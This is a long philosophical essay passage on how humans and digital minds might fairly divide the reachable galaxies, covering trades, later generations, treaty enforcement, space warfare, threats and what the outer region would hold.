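Measuring shares by satisfaction also penalises people who have learned to want little. A housekeeper who never expected more than a room of her own might say that it gives her 99% of what she wants, and her employer could use this to justify keeping the rest of the house. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain why 0.01% of resources would be 90% as good for humans as all of them. Bostrom had earlier suggested that advanced technology might offer humans new,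 resource-intensive ways to reach very high wellbeing. If it does, people who seem content with a dozen stars may not know how much better their lives could be with more.

Fairness also depends on the starting shares. *If stars were given out today* allots stars in proportion to present wealth, which it puts at about 450 trillion dollars in total. Elon Musk, with 432 billion dollars at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million stars even if only the Milky Way were divided. A person with no savings would get none and could not gain from trade, because they would have nothing to sell.

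This suggests starting from equal shares and letting the people who care less about distant galaxies bargain together, but it doesn't require giving each side the same number of stars.

### Buying from people who may not know what they are selling

Effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the ways of doing the most good, are among the few people who already think about distant galaxies, so they could probably buy other people's future claims to those galaxies very cheaply today. One critic compares this to buying up a village's shared rivers and reservoirs because you know that a drought is coming and the villagers do not. The decent thing would be to warn them and share the water. By the same reasoning, effective altruists should leave the galaxies alone until everybody understands what is at stake, and then divide them fairly.

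A defender of the trade replies that the villagers want water as much as anyone does and would refuse to sell if they had heard the forecast, whereas someone could know everything about Andromeda and still not want it. The defender imagines a planet with two intelligent species. One wants as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants to protect a particular teacup, a holy relic. They agree that the paperclip-makers will settle the cosmos but leave the teacup-protectors a sphere perhaps 100 light years across. Neither species seems to have cheated the other. Filling half the universe with teacups instead would deprive the paperclip-makers of half of what they want and do nothing for a species that cares about only one teacup.

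The paperclip-makers also promise not to put the teacup at risk. Without that promise, they would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the universe and a 40% chance of destroying it, because it would raise the expected number of paperclips by a fifth. That gamble would horrify the teacup-protectors. People in a preserve would likewise need a veto over any experiment elsewhere that could destroy them, and no amount of extra territory would replace that veto.

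It is unclear whether people who don't want galaxies are more like the villagers or the teacup-protectors. Their indifference does not seem to come from a poor grasp of big numbers, since astronomers work with numbers like 20 billion every day and, as far as anyone can tell, are no keener than other people to own galaxies. But buyers may know more than sellers about how soon spacecraft could leave, like a geologist who offers to buy a farm without mentioning the oil underneath it.

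People can also be wrong about what they will want. The woman in Forethought's model of spending would spend every dollar after the first 400 on copies of herself. While she had less than 400 dollars, she would seem to have ordinary wants and no interest in galaxies. If she sold her galaxies then, she would probably regret it once she was rich, even if the buyer had told her everything there was to know about space. But the pilgrim who wants to bathe in the Ganges might never regret selling. So indifference to scale may be a mistake in some people and a value in others, and a buyer cannot easily tell which.

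A useful test is whether the seller would still agree after learning what the buyer knows and living with great wealth for some time. Forethought observes that the impartial side might get better terms by bargaining early, which seems like a reason to distrust early bargains. A thousand-year delay would lose only about 3,000 galaxies out of 20 billion, so a buyer who wants an agreement this decade should have another reason to hurry, such as a real danger that someone else will seize everything first.

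Waiting also raises the question of whose wishes should count. A buyer could try to bargain with people as they would be after long reflection, but nobody knows what those people would want, and it is patronising to override someone's actual wishes on a guess. Forbidding people to sell is also patronising. One compromise would be to let them sell now and cancel the sale at any time before the spacecraft leave, since cancelling after settlers had arrived would mean evicting them.

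The drought comparison also depends on how big the preserve is. If humans kept only the solar system, they could run out of energy while their neighbours had plenty. Some stars in the Milky Way will last two thousand times as long as the Sun, so people who kept the whole galaxy would have light for about as long as anyone else.

The teacup story leaves out people who care about what the buyers do. Someone might fully understand the scale and still think that filling the universe with minds would be worse than leaving the stars undisturbed. She might sell one star, but only in return for a promise to leave the rest alone. When her neighbours sell theirs, she loses something she cares about and gets nothing in exchange. Carlsmith might call hers a meddling preference if the galaxies properly belonged to the buyers, but on his view they do not yet belong to anyone. Disclosure and delay would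 not help her, because she objects to how the outer region would be used.

### People born after the bargain

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the distribution of resources might be fixed indefinitely this century. The common-sense utopia it describes has 100 billion inhabitants at any one time. If each lived for a hundred years and the preserve lasted a billion years, 10^18 people would live there in total, more than 100 million for every person alive when the treaty was signed.

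People born after the treaty would not all share the values of those who signed it. A farmer's great-granddaughter might become a total utilitarian, or might just want to see another galaxy, and a settler's descendants might long for a village and a few fields. We could not justify the treaty to them by saying that they would never have been born without it, because the same argument would excuse us for ruining the climate.

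Dividing the cosmos now would bind later generations, much as everybody is born inside borders that somebody else drew. Portugal and Spain could still agree to move their border, but no future government could recover a galaxy that had passed out of reach. Any other policy would also bind later generations to some extent. If our generation converted everything, they could not get the Milky Way back, and if we stayed at home, the number of galaxies they could reach would shrink every year. The objection therefore applies only to terms that bind them more than necessary.

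One way to make the terms less strict is to let people move between the regions, provided they follow the rules of the one they join. Moving out of the preserve is fairly simple, but moving in is much harder, because settlers in the outermost seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies could never come back. Eventually they could not even send a request to return. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on what advanced civilisations might do with their resources, notes that the parts of an intergalactic civilisation will in time lose the ability to communicate.

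For the nearest eighth of the galaxies, the difficulty would be the number of applicants. On Häggström's illustrative figures, those 2.5 billion galaxies could hold 2.5 × 10^54 beings. If one in every 10^40 of them applied to live in the preserve, there would be 2.5 × 10^14 applicants, or about 30,000 times the present human population. A right of entry would therefore need a strict quota, and most people who wanted to enter would probably never be able to.

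Another weakness of the right to leave is that there may be nowhere left to go. The treaty could deal with this by reserving some galaxies for later generations. A thousandth of the outer region would be 20 million galaxies, with at least one star for each of the 10^18 future inhabitants of the preserve. It would make sense to reserve the nearest galaxies, those within about 1.65 billion light years, because the most distant ones go out of range first. If the distances between galaxies double every 12 billion years, spacecraft leaving at any time in about the next 40 billion years could still reach all of the reserve.

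Total utilitarians would lose a tenth of a percent of the outer region. That is a small share, but it is 20 million times as much as they gave up by sparing the Milky Way, so anyone who agreed with Häggström about absolute losses would be appalled. Total utilitarians might offer to use the reserved galaxies until somebody claimed them, but the inhabitants would then face future eviction, the same problem that made dividing the cosmos by era so unattractive. The galaxies would have to stay empty, or nearly empty, for the reservation to mean much.

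### Neighbours with stronger claims

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like believing in the supremacy of one's own race. They offer two principles as a check, both from a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of.
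- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** the same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence.

Suppose someone scans the farmer's brain and runs an exact digital copy, with the same thoughts and feelings. On these principles, the copy matters as much as he does, so a treaty that admitted him to the preserve but shut out the copy merely for being digital would be hard to defend. A treaty that set the preserve aside for a way of life, and admitted anyone willing to live that way, would be easier to defend. It could still be unfair in practice if that way of life required a human body, just as a club can exclude the poor by charging high fees.

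The principles settle less than their names suggest. *Questions about and Objections* notes that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principles and still deny digital minds any moral status. The principles also apply only to beings with the same functionality and experience. Shulman and Bostrom expect many digital minds to be very unlike us, and if they are, treating them differently need not be prejudice. But that difference would not justify giving less weight to beings with greater needs or higher moral status than ours.

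Equal status need not mean equal resources either. As *Questions about and Objections* points out, governments pay disability benefits that other citizens cannot claim, and few people call this unfair discrimination. Humans could claim more than digital minds on the same grounds, because we need more resources to stay alive. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a human life uses 120 times as much energy as a digital one, so an argument from need might justify giving us 120 times as much. It would not justify giving us a galaxy, because on Häggström's figures, the resources behind each inhabitant of a Milky Way preserve could support 10^21 other beings, and 8 billion people now live on about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light.

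Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement by asking whether we would accept it among humans in similar circumstances. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many babies they made, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves before an election, the copies might have to share one vote. So similar limits on digital minds that can multiply this fast need not be discriminatory.

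The same test applies to the preserve. If a thousand islanders held a continent under an old treaty while a billion prosperous people lived across the sea, many of us would let the islanders keep their ancestral land. If the billion were starving, hardly anyone would. The outer region could resemble either case. Shulman and Bostrom warn that economic pressure could lead to digital minds being constantly deleted to make room for newer versions. Minds that could live for a very long time but die young would have an especially strong claim to more resources. The preserve would be much easier to justify if a treaty limited the number of minds in the outer region so that everyone there had enough.

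Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with costly minorities, such as the elderly and the British royal family, shows that a community can treat everyone as equals without spending every pound where it does the most good. But most of us expect to grow old, and British voters could stop paying for the royal family. The majority in the outer region would inherit an obligation that a tiny minority had created before that majority existed. Shulman and Bostrom say their case would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed the arrangement, though people might have designed the minds to endorse it.

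Shulman and Bostrom defend the human share as a practical compromise that respects uncertainty and reduces conflict, whether or not it is ideal in moral theory. Their argument probably can't establish more than that. Some bargaining theories of fairness would go further and give humans a large share because we would hold most of the power at the start. Shulman and Bostrom think this comes perilously close to "might makes right". This justification would also stop protecting humans as soon as the balance of power changed.

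### Worse lives inside the preserve

The people who seem privileged by the division might have the worse lives. In the innermost shell of *Stratified Utopia*, people die at ordinary ages, while two shells further out they live for centuries. A girl on Earth could die of leukaemia at six even though doctors a few light years away could easily have cured her.

The essay makes this harder to justify by putting "firewalls" between the shells, so that people in the inner ones do not know about the outer ones. It gives three reasons. People who want an ordinary life do not want to live in a science fiction story. They might also find it hard to care about a school play or a promotion if they knew what was happening in other galaxies. And beings in the outer shells could otherwise change the inner ones by offering trades, making arguments or just revealing that they exist.

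Some adults would choose a short, traditional life over a long, strange one, and letting them have it would be fair if they knew about both. Firewalls would prevent that choice by hiding the alternative. They would also make the right to leave useless, because it would not occur to anyone to use it. The girl with leukaemia is the worst case, since neither she nor her parents would know that a cure existed. Courts sometimes order a blood transfusion for a child even when the parents know what they are refusing and object on religious grounds.

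*Stratified Utopia* acknowledges that sacrificing people's welfare for tradition and freedom is unjust, and proposes a remedy called uplifting. People who die in the inner shells would wake up in a shell further out, either physically or as uploaded minds, if they would have endorsed this on reflection. Anyone whose worldview includes the finality of death would stay dead. Another version would copy people at several points in their lives, so that one copy stays on Earth while another moves outwards.

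Uplifting might be wonderful for those who woke up, but it has problems. Something would have to watch everyone in the preserve closely enough to save them at the moment of death, so they would not really have the ordinary life they were promised. It would also have to guess what they would say on reflection, after keeping them ignorant of the facts they would need. And if an uploaded copy is not the same person, the girl who died of leukaemia has gained nothing, even if someone with her memories lives happily elsewhere.

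Telling people the truth would be simpler. Amish communities baptise people only when they are old enough to decide for themselves, and many choose to stay. A preserve could teach children what lies beyond it, let adults leave, and bring in medicine for anyone too young to choose. Some of its traditions would fade as a result, and the innermost shell might come to resemble the third or fourth. People who thought a tradition was worth having only if nobody knew the alternatives would object, but satisfying them would mean keeping other people ignorant.

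This inequality is a reason to keep the border open in both directions, as far as physics and quotas allow, and to let information cross it even where people cannot. It does not justify abandoning the outer region, because emptying distant galaxies would not lengthen any life on Earth.

### What better terms could not fix

Better terms would answer most of these complaints, although some of the terms would conflict with each other. Free movement and open information would help later generations and sick children, but they would also change the way of life the preserve was meant to protect. Reserving more galaxies for people not yet born would take them from the impartial side. A limit on numbers in the outer region would keep its inhabitants out of poverty, but a total utilitarian signed the treaty to create as much wellbeing as possible, and might not sign one with such a limit.

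Two objections would remain under any terms. People who want distant stars left untouched would object to any treaty that gave the outer region to optimisation, however fairly the signatories treated one another. If resources should always go to whoever has the stronger claim, super-beneficiaries could object to any preserve, even one the size of Earth.

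## Whether the division could last

Fair terms offer no protection if one side can later ignore them. When the two sides sign a treaty, they live on the same planet and each can seriously harm the other. Once settlers have spread through the outer region, the impartial side will hold 20 billion galaxies and the local side will hold one. The impartial side will then be stronger and will already have everything it bargained for.

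### How power would shift

In the Nash bargain, the local side keeps the whole Milky Way as long as its chance of winning a fight for everything is at least about 1 in 10 billion. It easily meets this condition while everybody lives on Earth. But suppose that after settlement each side's chance of winning is proportional to the stars it holds. The local side would then have a chance of 1 in 20 billion, and if the other side insisted on a new bargain, the same calculation would leave the local side with half its galaxy. That would halve its chance of winning, so it would lose half of what was left in the next bargain. After 37 rounds it would have less than one of its original 100 billion stars, even though each bargain was better for it than fighting.

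Power could also shift before anyone leaves the solar system. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could seize unclaimed resources there, gain perhaps a billion times the energy that Earth receives from the Sun, and dominate everyone else without a war. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how machines would turn asteroids into solar panels around the Sun, which would then power more machines. After four years of this growth, a newcomer would have to invest about 80 times the leader's original stake to catch up, or 40 billion dollars to match an initial 500 million. One reader replied that no group with the technology would give a rival a year's start.

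The winner could then claim the outer region very quickly. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. A group that could do this would no longer need anyone's agreement, so the local side has to get its treaty before anybody controls most of the Sun's energy.

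### Attack and defence in space

A weak preserve might still survive if territory in space is much easier to hold than to take (defence-dominance). This advantage has never lasted on Earth, because attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. Forethought suggests it could last indefinitely in space if star systems are still easy to defend after people have discovered every important technology. Whoever first received a star system could then keep it as long as they liked.

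Beren Millidge, who is not a physicist, tests this idea against known physics in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). The essay imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which each side can use the energy of its entire galaxy. The most frightening weapon would be a laser. A single beam powered by all of Andromeda's stars could deliver enough energy in about a thousandth of a second to blow Earth apart, and nobody would see it coming, because no warning can travel faster than light. But the attackers would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random.

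Projectiles could steer towards a moving target as they approached. However, if they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, the light from their launch would reach the defenders more than 250,000 years before they did. The defenders could make them miss with a small push from a laser, without having to destroy them. Invasion ships would be at an even greater disadvantage, because they would have to slow down and their engines would make them visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that a well-prepared galaxy could hold off an equal one using far fewer resources than the attacker.

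But the preserve would have trouble preparing for an attack. Millidge advises defenders to abandon planets and fixed stations around stars, and to scatter into billions of habitats on shifting orbits, so that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". People who want to live near Jerusalem, the Ganges or the family farm cannot do that, because the things they most want to keep are on a planet whose position an enemy could predict millions of years in advance. They could scatter their weapons and keep backups of their knowledge, but a surprise attack could still destroy Earth.

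Human bodies are another weakness. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that an attacker could spray radiation across a large area and give everyone cancer, while machines kept working. Its author guesses that a star system surrounded by solar panels could use a fifth of its energy, or perhaps only a twentieth, to resist an equal system attacking with all of its energy. At those ratios, the preserve could hold out against five to twenty times its own strength. But about 2.5 billion galaxies are close enough for their settlers to send something back to us. Greater distances should improve the defenders' odds, but the improvement would have to be more than a hundred-million-fold for the preserve to match a united outer region.

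Galaxies would be very hard to unite, since messages between them take millions or billions of years. Millidge thinks that conquering a defended galaxy would take more resources than the galaxy was worth, so only attackers driven by ideological hatred would try. But whether conquest is worthwhile depends on how long the war lasts. A total utilitarian could use ten million years of one galaxy's output on a war and recover it a thousand times over if the conquered galaxy then produced hedonium for ten billion years. Millidge expects wars between equals to last millions or even billions of years, but a large alliance might win sooner.

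The preserve's safety depends on its size. Millidge finds attack and defence much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, where information is only years old. A preserve limited to the solar system, inside a Milky Way full of optimisers, would therefore be in the most dangerous position. A preserve covering the whole Local Group would be safest. The impartial side would give up 55 galaxies instead of one, or about 1 in 360 million. The expansion of space would eventually put every other galaxy out of range, after which the preserve would need no treaty to protect it from outsiders.

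### Values that drift apart

Neither side has a reason to attack as long as both still want what they wanted when they signed the agreement. But *Stratified Utopia* warns that a group that comes to care more about a place may try to capture it. The danger is greater from the minds in Andromeda, which might have the means to take the Milky Way if they came to want it, whereas people in the preserve would have no means of taking distant galaxies.

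Some drift seems likely over such distances. A signal from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, several times as long as our species has existed. Suppose that each of the 2.5 billion galaxies within range had a one in a billion chance of becoming hostile in any million years. The preserve could then expect two or three new enemies every million years. These enemies would probably act alone, and a defended galaxy has a good chance against a single enemy of its own size. The preserve would be in more danger if all the galaxies adopted the same hostile idea.

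Settlers might prevent drift by altering their own minds. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that some will make them permanent. A settler could give herself a permanent wish to leave the Milky Way alone. But a religious zealot could use the same technique to become immune to all evidence against his faith, and a settler who could never reconsider the treaty would likewise be unable to notice if it was causing terrible harm.

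### Machines that enforce the treaty

Machines could instead enforce the agreement, without any change to the settlers' minds. Forethought, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, explains how a government could do this with a constitution. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then give that AI authority over the police and the armed forces, which would themselves be AIs and robots. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever the enforcers learned something new, the government could reload an original copy to check that their goals had not changed. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

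Two sides could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all the other's military and police machines were loyal to the treaty. That would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably. If it became possible, distance would be much less of an obstacle, because every spacecraft could carry an enforcer that didn't have to wait for orders from Earth.

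The treaty would still have to cover events that its signatories had not foreseen. For example, the Milky Way and Andromeda may merge within the next ten billion years, and a treaty that gave one to each side would need a rule for who owned the combined galaxy. The original copies would know what the signatories had intended, but that would not help if the signatories had never considered the question. If the enforcers all shared a misunderstanding, they would spread it to every galaxy they reached.

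### Minds designed to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a population of digital minds in which a large majority are happy and want to protect humans and the institutions that keep them safe. These minds would design the next generation to want the same. The preserve could then survive even if it were weak, because most of those with the power to destroy it would want to protect it.

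Minds without any concern for humans could use the resources that others left alone, but in most places they would gain almost nothing, because settlers give up so little by respecting the preserve. Evolutionary pressure against the division would be greatest in nearby galaxies, where settlers could realistically take the Milky Way and greatly increase their resources. Copying errors could also remove the wish to protect humans, even if losing it brought no advantage.

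Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to design minds so that they will consent, and compare this to shaping human children. Parents and schools teach respect for older generations and existing institutions, and few people object. Many more would object to editing sperm and eggs so that children were born with a particular loyalty. Even if the procedure were safe and every family could afford it, the parents would be controlling their child's inclinations in detail, by a method that bypassed the child's own mind entirely.

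They see two differences between digital minds and engineered children. A child whose parents edit nothing will still have a nature of her own, but a programmer has no such default and must choose some goals. An engineered child might also have deeper wishes that conflict with her loyalty, and sacrifice too much for her parents out of guilt. A digital mind could be more unified, or its makers could add respect for humans with a "light touch" that caused no inner conflict and did not interfere with the rest of its life.

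Because a new mind has no default goals, choosing goals for it cannot be wrong in itself, but choosing goals that make it a contented servant still could be. A better defence of instilling a wish to leave one galaxy in 20 billion alone is that the wish would be a small part of anyone's life, more like respecting a neighbour's fence than devoting oneself to the neighbour. A preference for working without rest, or for dying young to make room for a newer model, would be much harder to defend.

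Even so, the minds' agreement would be poor evidence that the treaty was fair. Forethought points out that a dictator could use the same method and would not need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. It also suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations whose makers have not fixed their views in advance. A better design might make the minds strongly reluctant to attack the preserve but leave them free to criticise the treaty and campaign to change it.

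### What people inside would not know

An outsider could also end the preserve without breaking the treaty, by persuading its inhabitants to give it up. The firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* stop information from flowing inwards partly to prevent this. Forethought considers the possibility that some ideas are so catchy that anyone who thinks about them is likely to adopt them and can never get free of them. If a mind far more intelligent than any human could design such ideas, a visitor might use them to persuade a whole planet to volunteer for conversion.

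But a complete firewall would make the preserve harder to defend. People who had never heard of the treaty could not notice a violation or ask for better terms. The defenders Millidge describes need enormous telescopes and a network of sensors extending far beyond their own galaxy. If ordinary people could not know what those instruments detected, some group of guardians would have to operate them in secret, and nobody else could check whether the guardians were honest.

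The secret would also be hard to keep. If settlers surrounded the stars of Andromeda with solar panels, anyone on Earth with a decent telescope could see the change once the light arrived, so the guardians would have to fake part of the sky or forbid astronomy.

A narrower barrier would protect people with much smaller downsides. Many countries let voters read whatever they like before an election but ban campaigning inside the polling station. The preserve could similarly let information in but keep out visitors and messages designed to manipulate particular people. Someone would still have to decide which messages counted as manipulation, but citizens who knew the filter existed could at least argue about it.

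### Threats

The two sides can also harm each other by threatening to create what the other hates. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob will probably wish Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in, whereas after an ordinary trade both people are glad to have met.

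The bargaining model can show how much a threat might be worth. In the version where the local side gives the distant galaxies a weight of 100, the Nash solution gives the impartial side about 75% of them. Now suppose the local side convincingly threatens to fill a tenth of its own distant galaxies with misery if there is no deal, and the impartial side considers a galaxy of misery ten times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good. Carrying out the threat would lower the local side's no-deal score from 100 points to 95 and the impartial side's from 50.5 to 0.5. The Nash solution then gives the impartial side only about 53% of the distant galaxies, a loss of 4.5 billion galaxies, even though the threat is never carried out.

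The threat works because carrying it out would hurt the victim much more than the person making it. In the original version of the model, where the local side hardly wants the distant galaxies, the same threat would not change the division. People who are content with the Milky Way have little reason to extort anything, so the danger comes mainly from those who always want more. People with good values might be especially likely to lose, since they care what happens to the victims and may be unwilling to make threats themselves.

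If people sometimes misjudge each other, or carry out a threat to prove they mean it, even rare threats could be disastrous. Suppose a galaxy of misery is 99 times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good. If people used 1% of the outer region to carry out threats, they would cancel the value of the other 99%. Forethought notes that misery might outweigh happiness either because it matters more morally or because it takes fewer resources to produce.

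The same conclusion can hold on views that set limits to value. Some of these views count good and bad things separately, with a maximum for each, and then subtract the bad from the good. A thousandth of the outer region is still 20 million galaxies, which might be enough to reach the maximum for bad things. If it is, and the two maximums are equal, the future could be no better than neutral, however well people used the rest. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying a maximum are least affected, provided they do not give bad things much more weight than good things.

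Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, but offers no method for doing so. It says it has not studied the problem in depth and that there is little public work on it, partly because learning about threats could make people more likely to use them. It also doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

A ban on threats would have to define them, and a list of forbidden things would not work, because some people find even hedonium horrifying. One test is whether the builder would still want the thing if nobody else minded it. A total utilitarian who fills a galaxy with hedonium passes, but Alice fails, because she would have no interest in mistreating animals if Bob did not care. Courts often struggle to prove motives, but enforcers that could read a machine's goals might be able to. A flat ban on creating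 extreme suffering would be easier to check, and it would remove the most dangerous threats whatever the motive.

### What to settle at the start

Some terms have to be agreed before anyone is able to break them. Forethought suggests, for example, a rule that no single country or company may use most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the accessible star systems and galaxies, this century. It also cites Ord's idea that new space laws should allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. Such rules might face little opposition now, because most governments think settling other stars is very far off.

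For other terms, Forethought prefers commitments that expire unless the parties renew them, and it cites the use of space resources as a question nobody yet knows enough to decide. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. In the 1960s, the countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. The fact that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought worries that people might spend huge amounts competing for influence each time an agreement came up for renewal.

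The preserve has a more serious problem with renewal, because its bargaining power collapses once the outer region is settled. Any renewal after that could be one of the 37 rounds that reduce it to nothing. The signatories should therefore make the preserve's boundary permanent and leave the use of the outer region open to revision. A mistake about the boundary would lose the impartial side one galaxy, or 55, whereas a mistake about what the settlers produce could waste all 20 billion.

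Little would be lost by delaying the spacecraft's departure to revise the plan. A 20-year delay would put about 60 galaxies out of reach. If the current plan would waste the entire outer region, the delay is worthwhile as long as it has a better than 1 in 300 million chance of leading people to discover this and choose a good plan instead.

Even after launch, some decisions could remain open. The spacecraft that Forethought describes could build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions, and hold their galaxies unused until a message came. On Ord's figures, more than half of the reachable galaxies could still receive a signal sent from Earth 3 billion years from now.

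However, this would give enormous power to whoever controlled the transmitter. Forethought warns that a government secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. To guard against this, the spacecraft could accept only instructions that both sides had approved, and ignore any that concerned the preserve. But if the two sides never agreed, the galaxies would stay empty, which would suit any voters on the local side who wanted distant space left untouched.

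## What the outer region would contain

Spacecraft could wait in distant galaxies for instructions, but someone would eventually have to write them. "Produce as much impartial value as possible" doesn't specify what to build. Machines would repeat any mistake in the instructions around every star in 20 billion galaxies, and the beings they created might be content with the result.

### Pleasure without lives

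*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that someone who set out to maximise pleasure would probably not create anything like human lives in a virtual world, where people meet, learn things and make art. Many people who like the idea of a cosmos full of happiness imagine something like this. But it might take far fewer resources to simulate a man who is about to propose, let him hear his girlfriend say yes, and repeat those few moments, without simulating the relationship that led up to them.

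Company also takes a lot of computation, because simulated people who know each other need some mental picture of each other. A thousand people form nearly 500,000 pairs, so simulating a thousand people who each live alone could take much less computation. The pleasure that requires the least might be that of a butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. The essay describes a universe full of copies of that one experience as undesirable.

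A hedonist can reply that only conscious beings feel pleasure, and that consciousness may require memories, plans and a sense of oneself over time. If so, the best way to produce pleasure would be to produce lives after all. The essay answers that anyone who needs this reassurance does not really think pleasure is all that matters, since they would reject the butterflies even if butterflies were the most efficient source of pleasure. That seems right, but it doesn't answer a hedonist who would accept the butterflies, and who could add that a butterfly's bliss, if real, feels as good to the butterfly as ours does to us.

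### Lives, giant minds and mixtures

The builders might instead choose flourishing lives. On Arbital's rough estimate, computers around each star could run 10^25 minds as complex as ours, or about 10^36 in a galaxy like the Milky Way. Häggström's illustrative figure for the best use of a galaxy was 10^45 happy beings, a billion times as many. If each being counts equally, a hedonist would think 20 billion galaxies of flourishing lives were worth only as much as 20 galaxies of hedonium. Someone who believes wellbeing needs friendship and knowledge might think filling all 20 billion with hedonium would waste them. Either mistake would waste vastly more than the single galaxy at stake in the dispute over the preserve.

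The number of minds can matter even when the total amount of pleasure stays the same. On critical-level views, a life makes the world better only by the amount that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. Suppose the level is 10 units. A mind that exists for one blissful second and gets 1 unit then counts as −9, and a galaxy with 10^45 of these minds would count as −9 × 10^45. If one enormous mind enjoyed all 10^45 units instead, the 10 units would be subtracted only once. Forethought warns that a future of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value on such a view, though a total utilitarian would see nothing wrong with it. There is a practical limit to how large a mind could usefully be, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and a mind of that size would think extremely slowly.

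The builders could also aim at several goods at once, as in Forethought's example of a compromise, where they create beings who are both blissful and wise. A mixture makes total failure less likely, but someone who believes in only one of the goods will think the builders devoted too many resources to the others.

| Contents | Close to the best if | Worth little, or harmful, if |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | Only pleasure matters, and every copy counts in full | Wellbeing needs more than pleasure, variety matters, or very short lives make the world worse |
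| Vast numbers of flourishing lives | Friendship, knowledge and achievement are part of wellbeing | Only pleasure matters, or the suffering in those lives outweighs the rest |
| A few enormous minds | A life counts only above some minimum | Variety matters, or relationships between people do |
| A mixture of goods | Several things matter, and one design can provide them all | One thing matters, and the mixture provides little of it |
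| Something unrecognisable | Ideal reflection is a reliable guide to value | Reflection has led us astray |

### A world that only a wiser self would want

The last row comes from a popular view about what makes things valuable. If there are no objective moral facts, perhaps each of us should value whatever we would value if we had full information and reasoned better. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) tests this view with a thought experiment.

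No human brain could hold full information, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

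Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has been corrupted. Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, but that proves little. A novel might turn everyone who read it into an egoist, and a bliss machine might convince everyone who tried it that nothing else mattered. An independent moral truth would let us distinguish insight from brainwashing, but the view assumes that there isn't one. People also don't have a fixed goal stored in their heads, as a paperclip-making robot might, that they could use to check for corruption. Carlsmith concludes that each of us has to decide how much authority to give these imagined selves.

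*Stratified Utopia* borrows the light patterns as one possible use for its outermost shell. Because that shell is the largest, this choice would give the most space to the use we understand least, and people on Earth could not see the result in time to change their minds.

### A small target

*No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought, calls a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. It argues that, on most plausible moral theories, only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

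Someone with linear values needs civilisation to use most of the galaxies, and to use them in almost exactly the right way. The second condition is harder to meet, because the best uses of a star are probably far better than nearly all the others. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, described a happiness so intense that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of it. In a survey that Forethought cites, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. A better argument is that a star's worth of matter can be arranged in a huge number of ways, most of them worthless. If builders used a design a tenth as good as the best one everywhere, they would lose nine-tenths of the possible value even if they filled every galaxy.

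Several small failures can also combine into a large one. Suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score on each factor is a half, but the average value of the future is (1/2)^5, or about 3%, and the chance of a mostly great future is less than one in a thousand. This model assumes that a low score on any one factor makes the total low. If the factors were added together instead, a free and varied civilisation with mediocre happiness would still do fairly well.

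Even under a theory that puts a ceiling on value, a little misery can do as much damage by accident as it could through threats if the theory counts good and bad things separately. Suppose that one star system of happy people gets halfway to the ceiling on good things, and that one star system of misery gets halfway to an equal limit on bad things. A civilisation that filled 10^22 star systems with joy and one with misery would then lose half the value it could have had. For scale, one part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which is about 400 trillion dollars, is four millionths of a cent.

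Theories that subtract the bad from the good first are more forgiving, but they have a strange implication. If happy galaxies exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, the whole would be worth no more than extinction on such a theory, yet adding one pleasant star system would make it mostly great. Forethought thinks that few plausible theories are forgiving, and that those few have serious problems.

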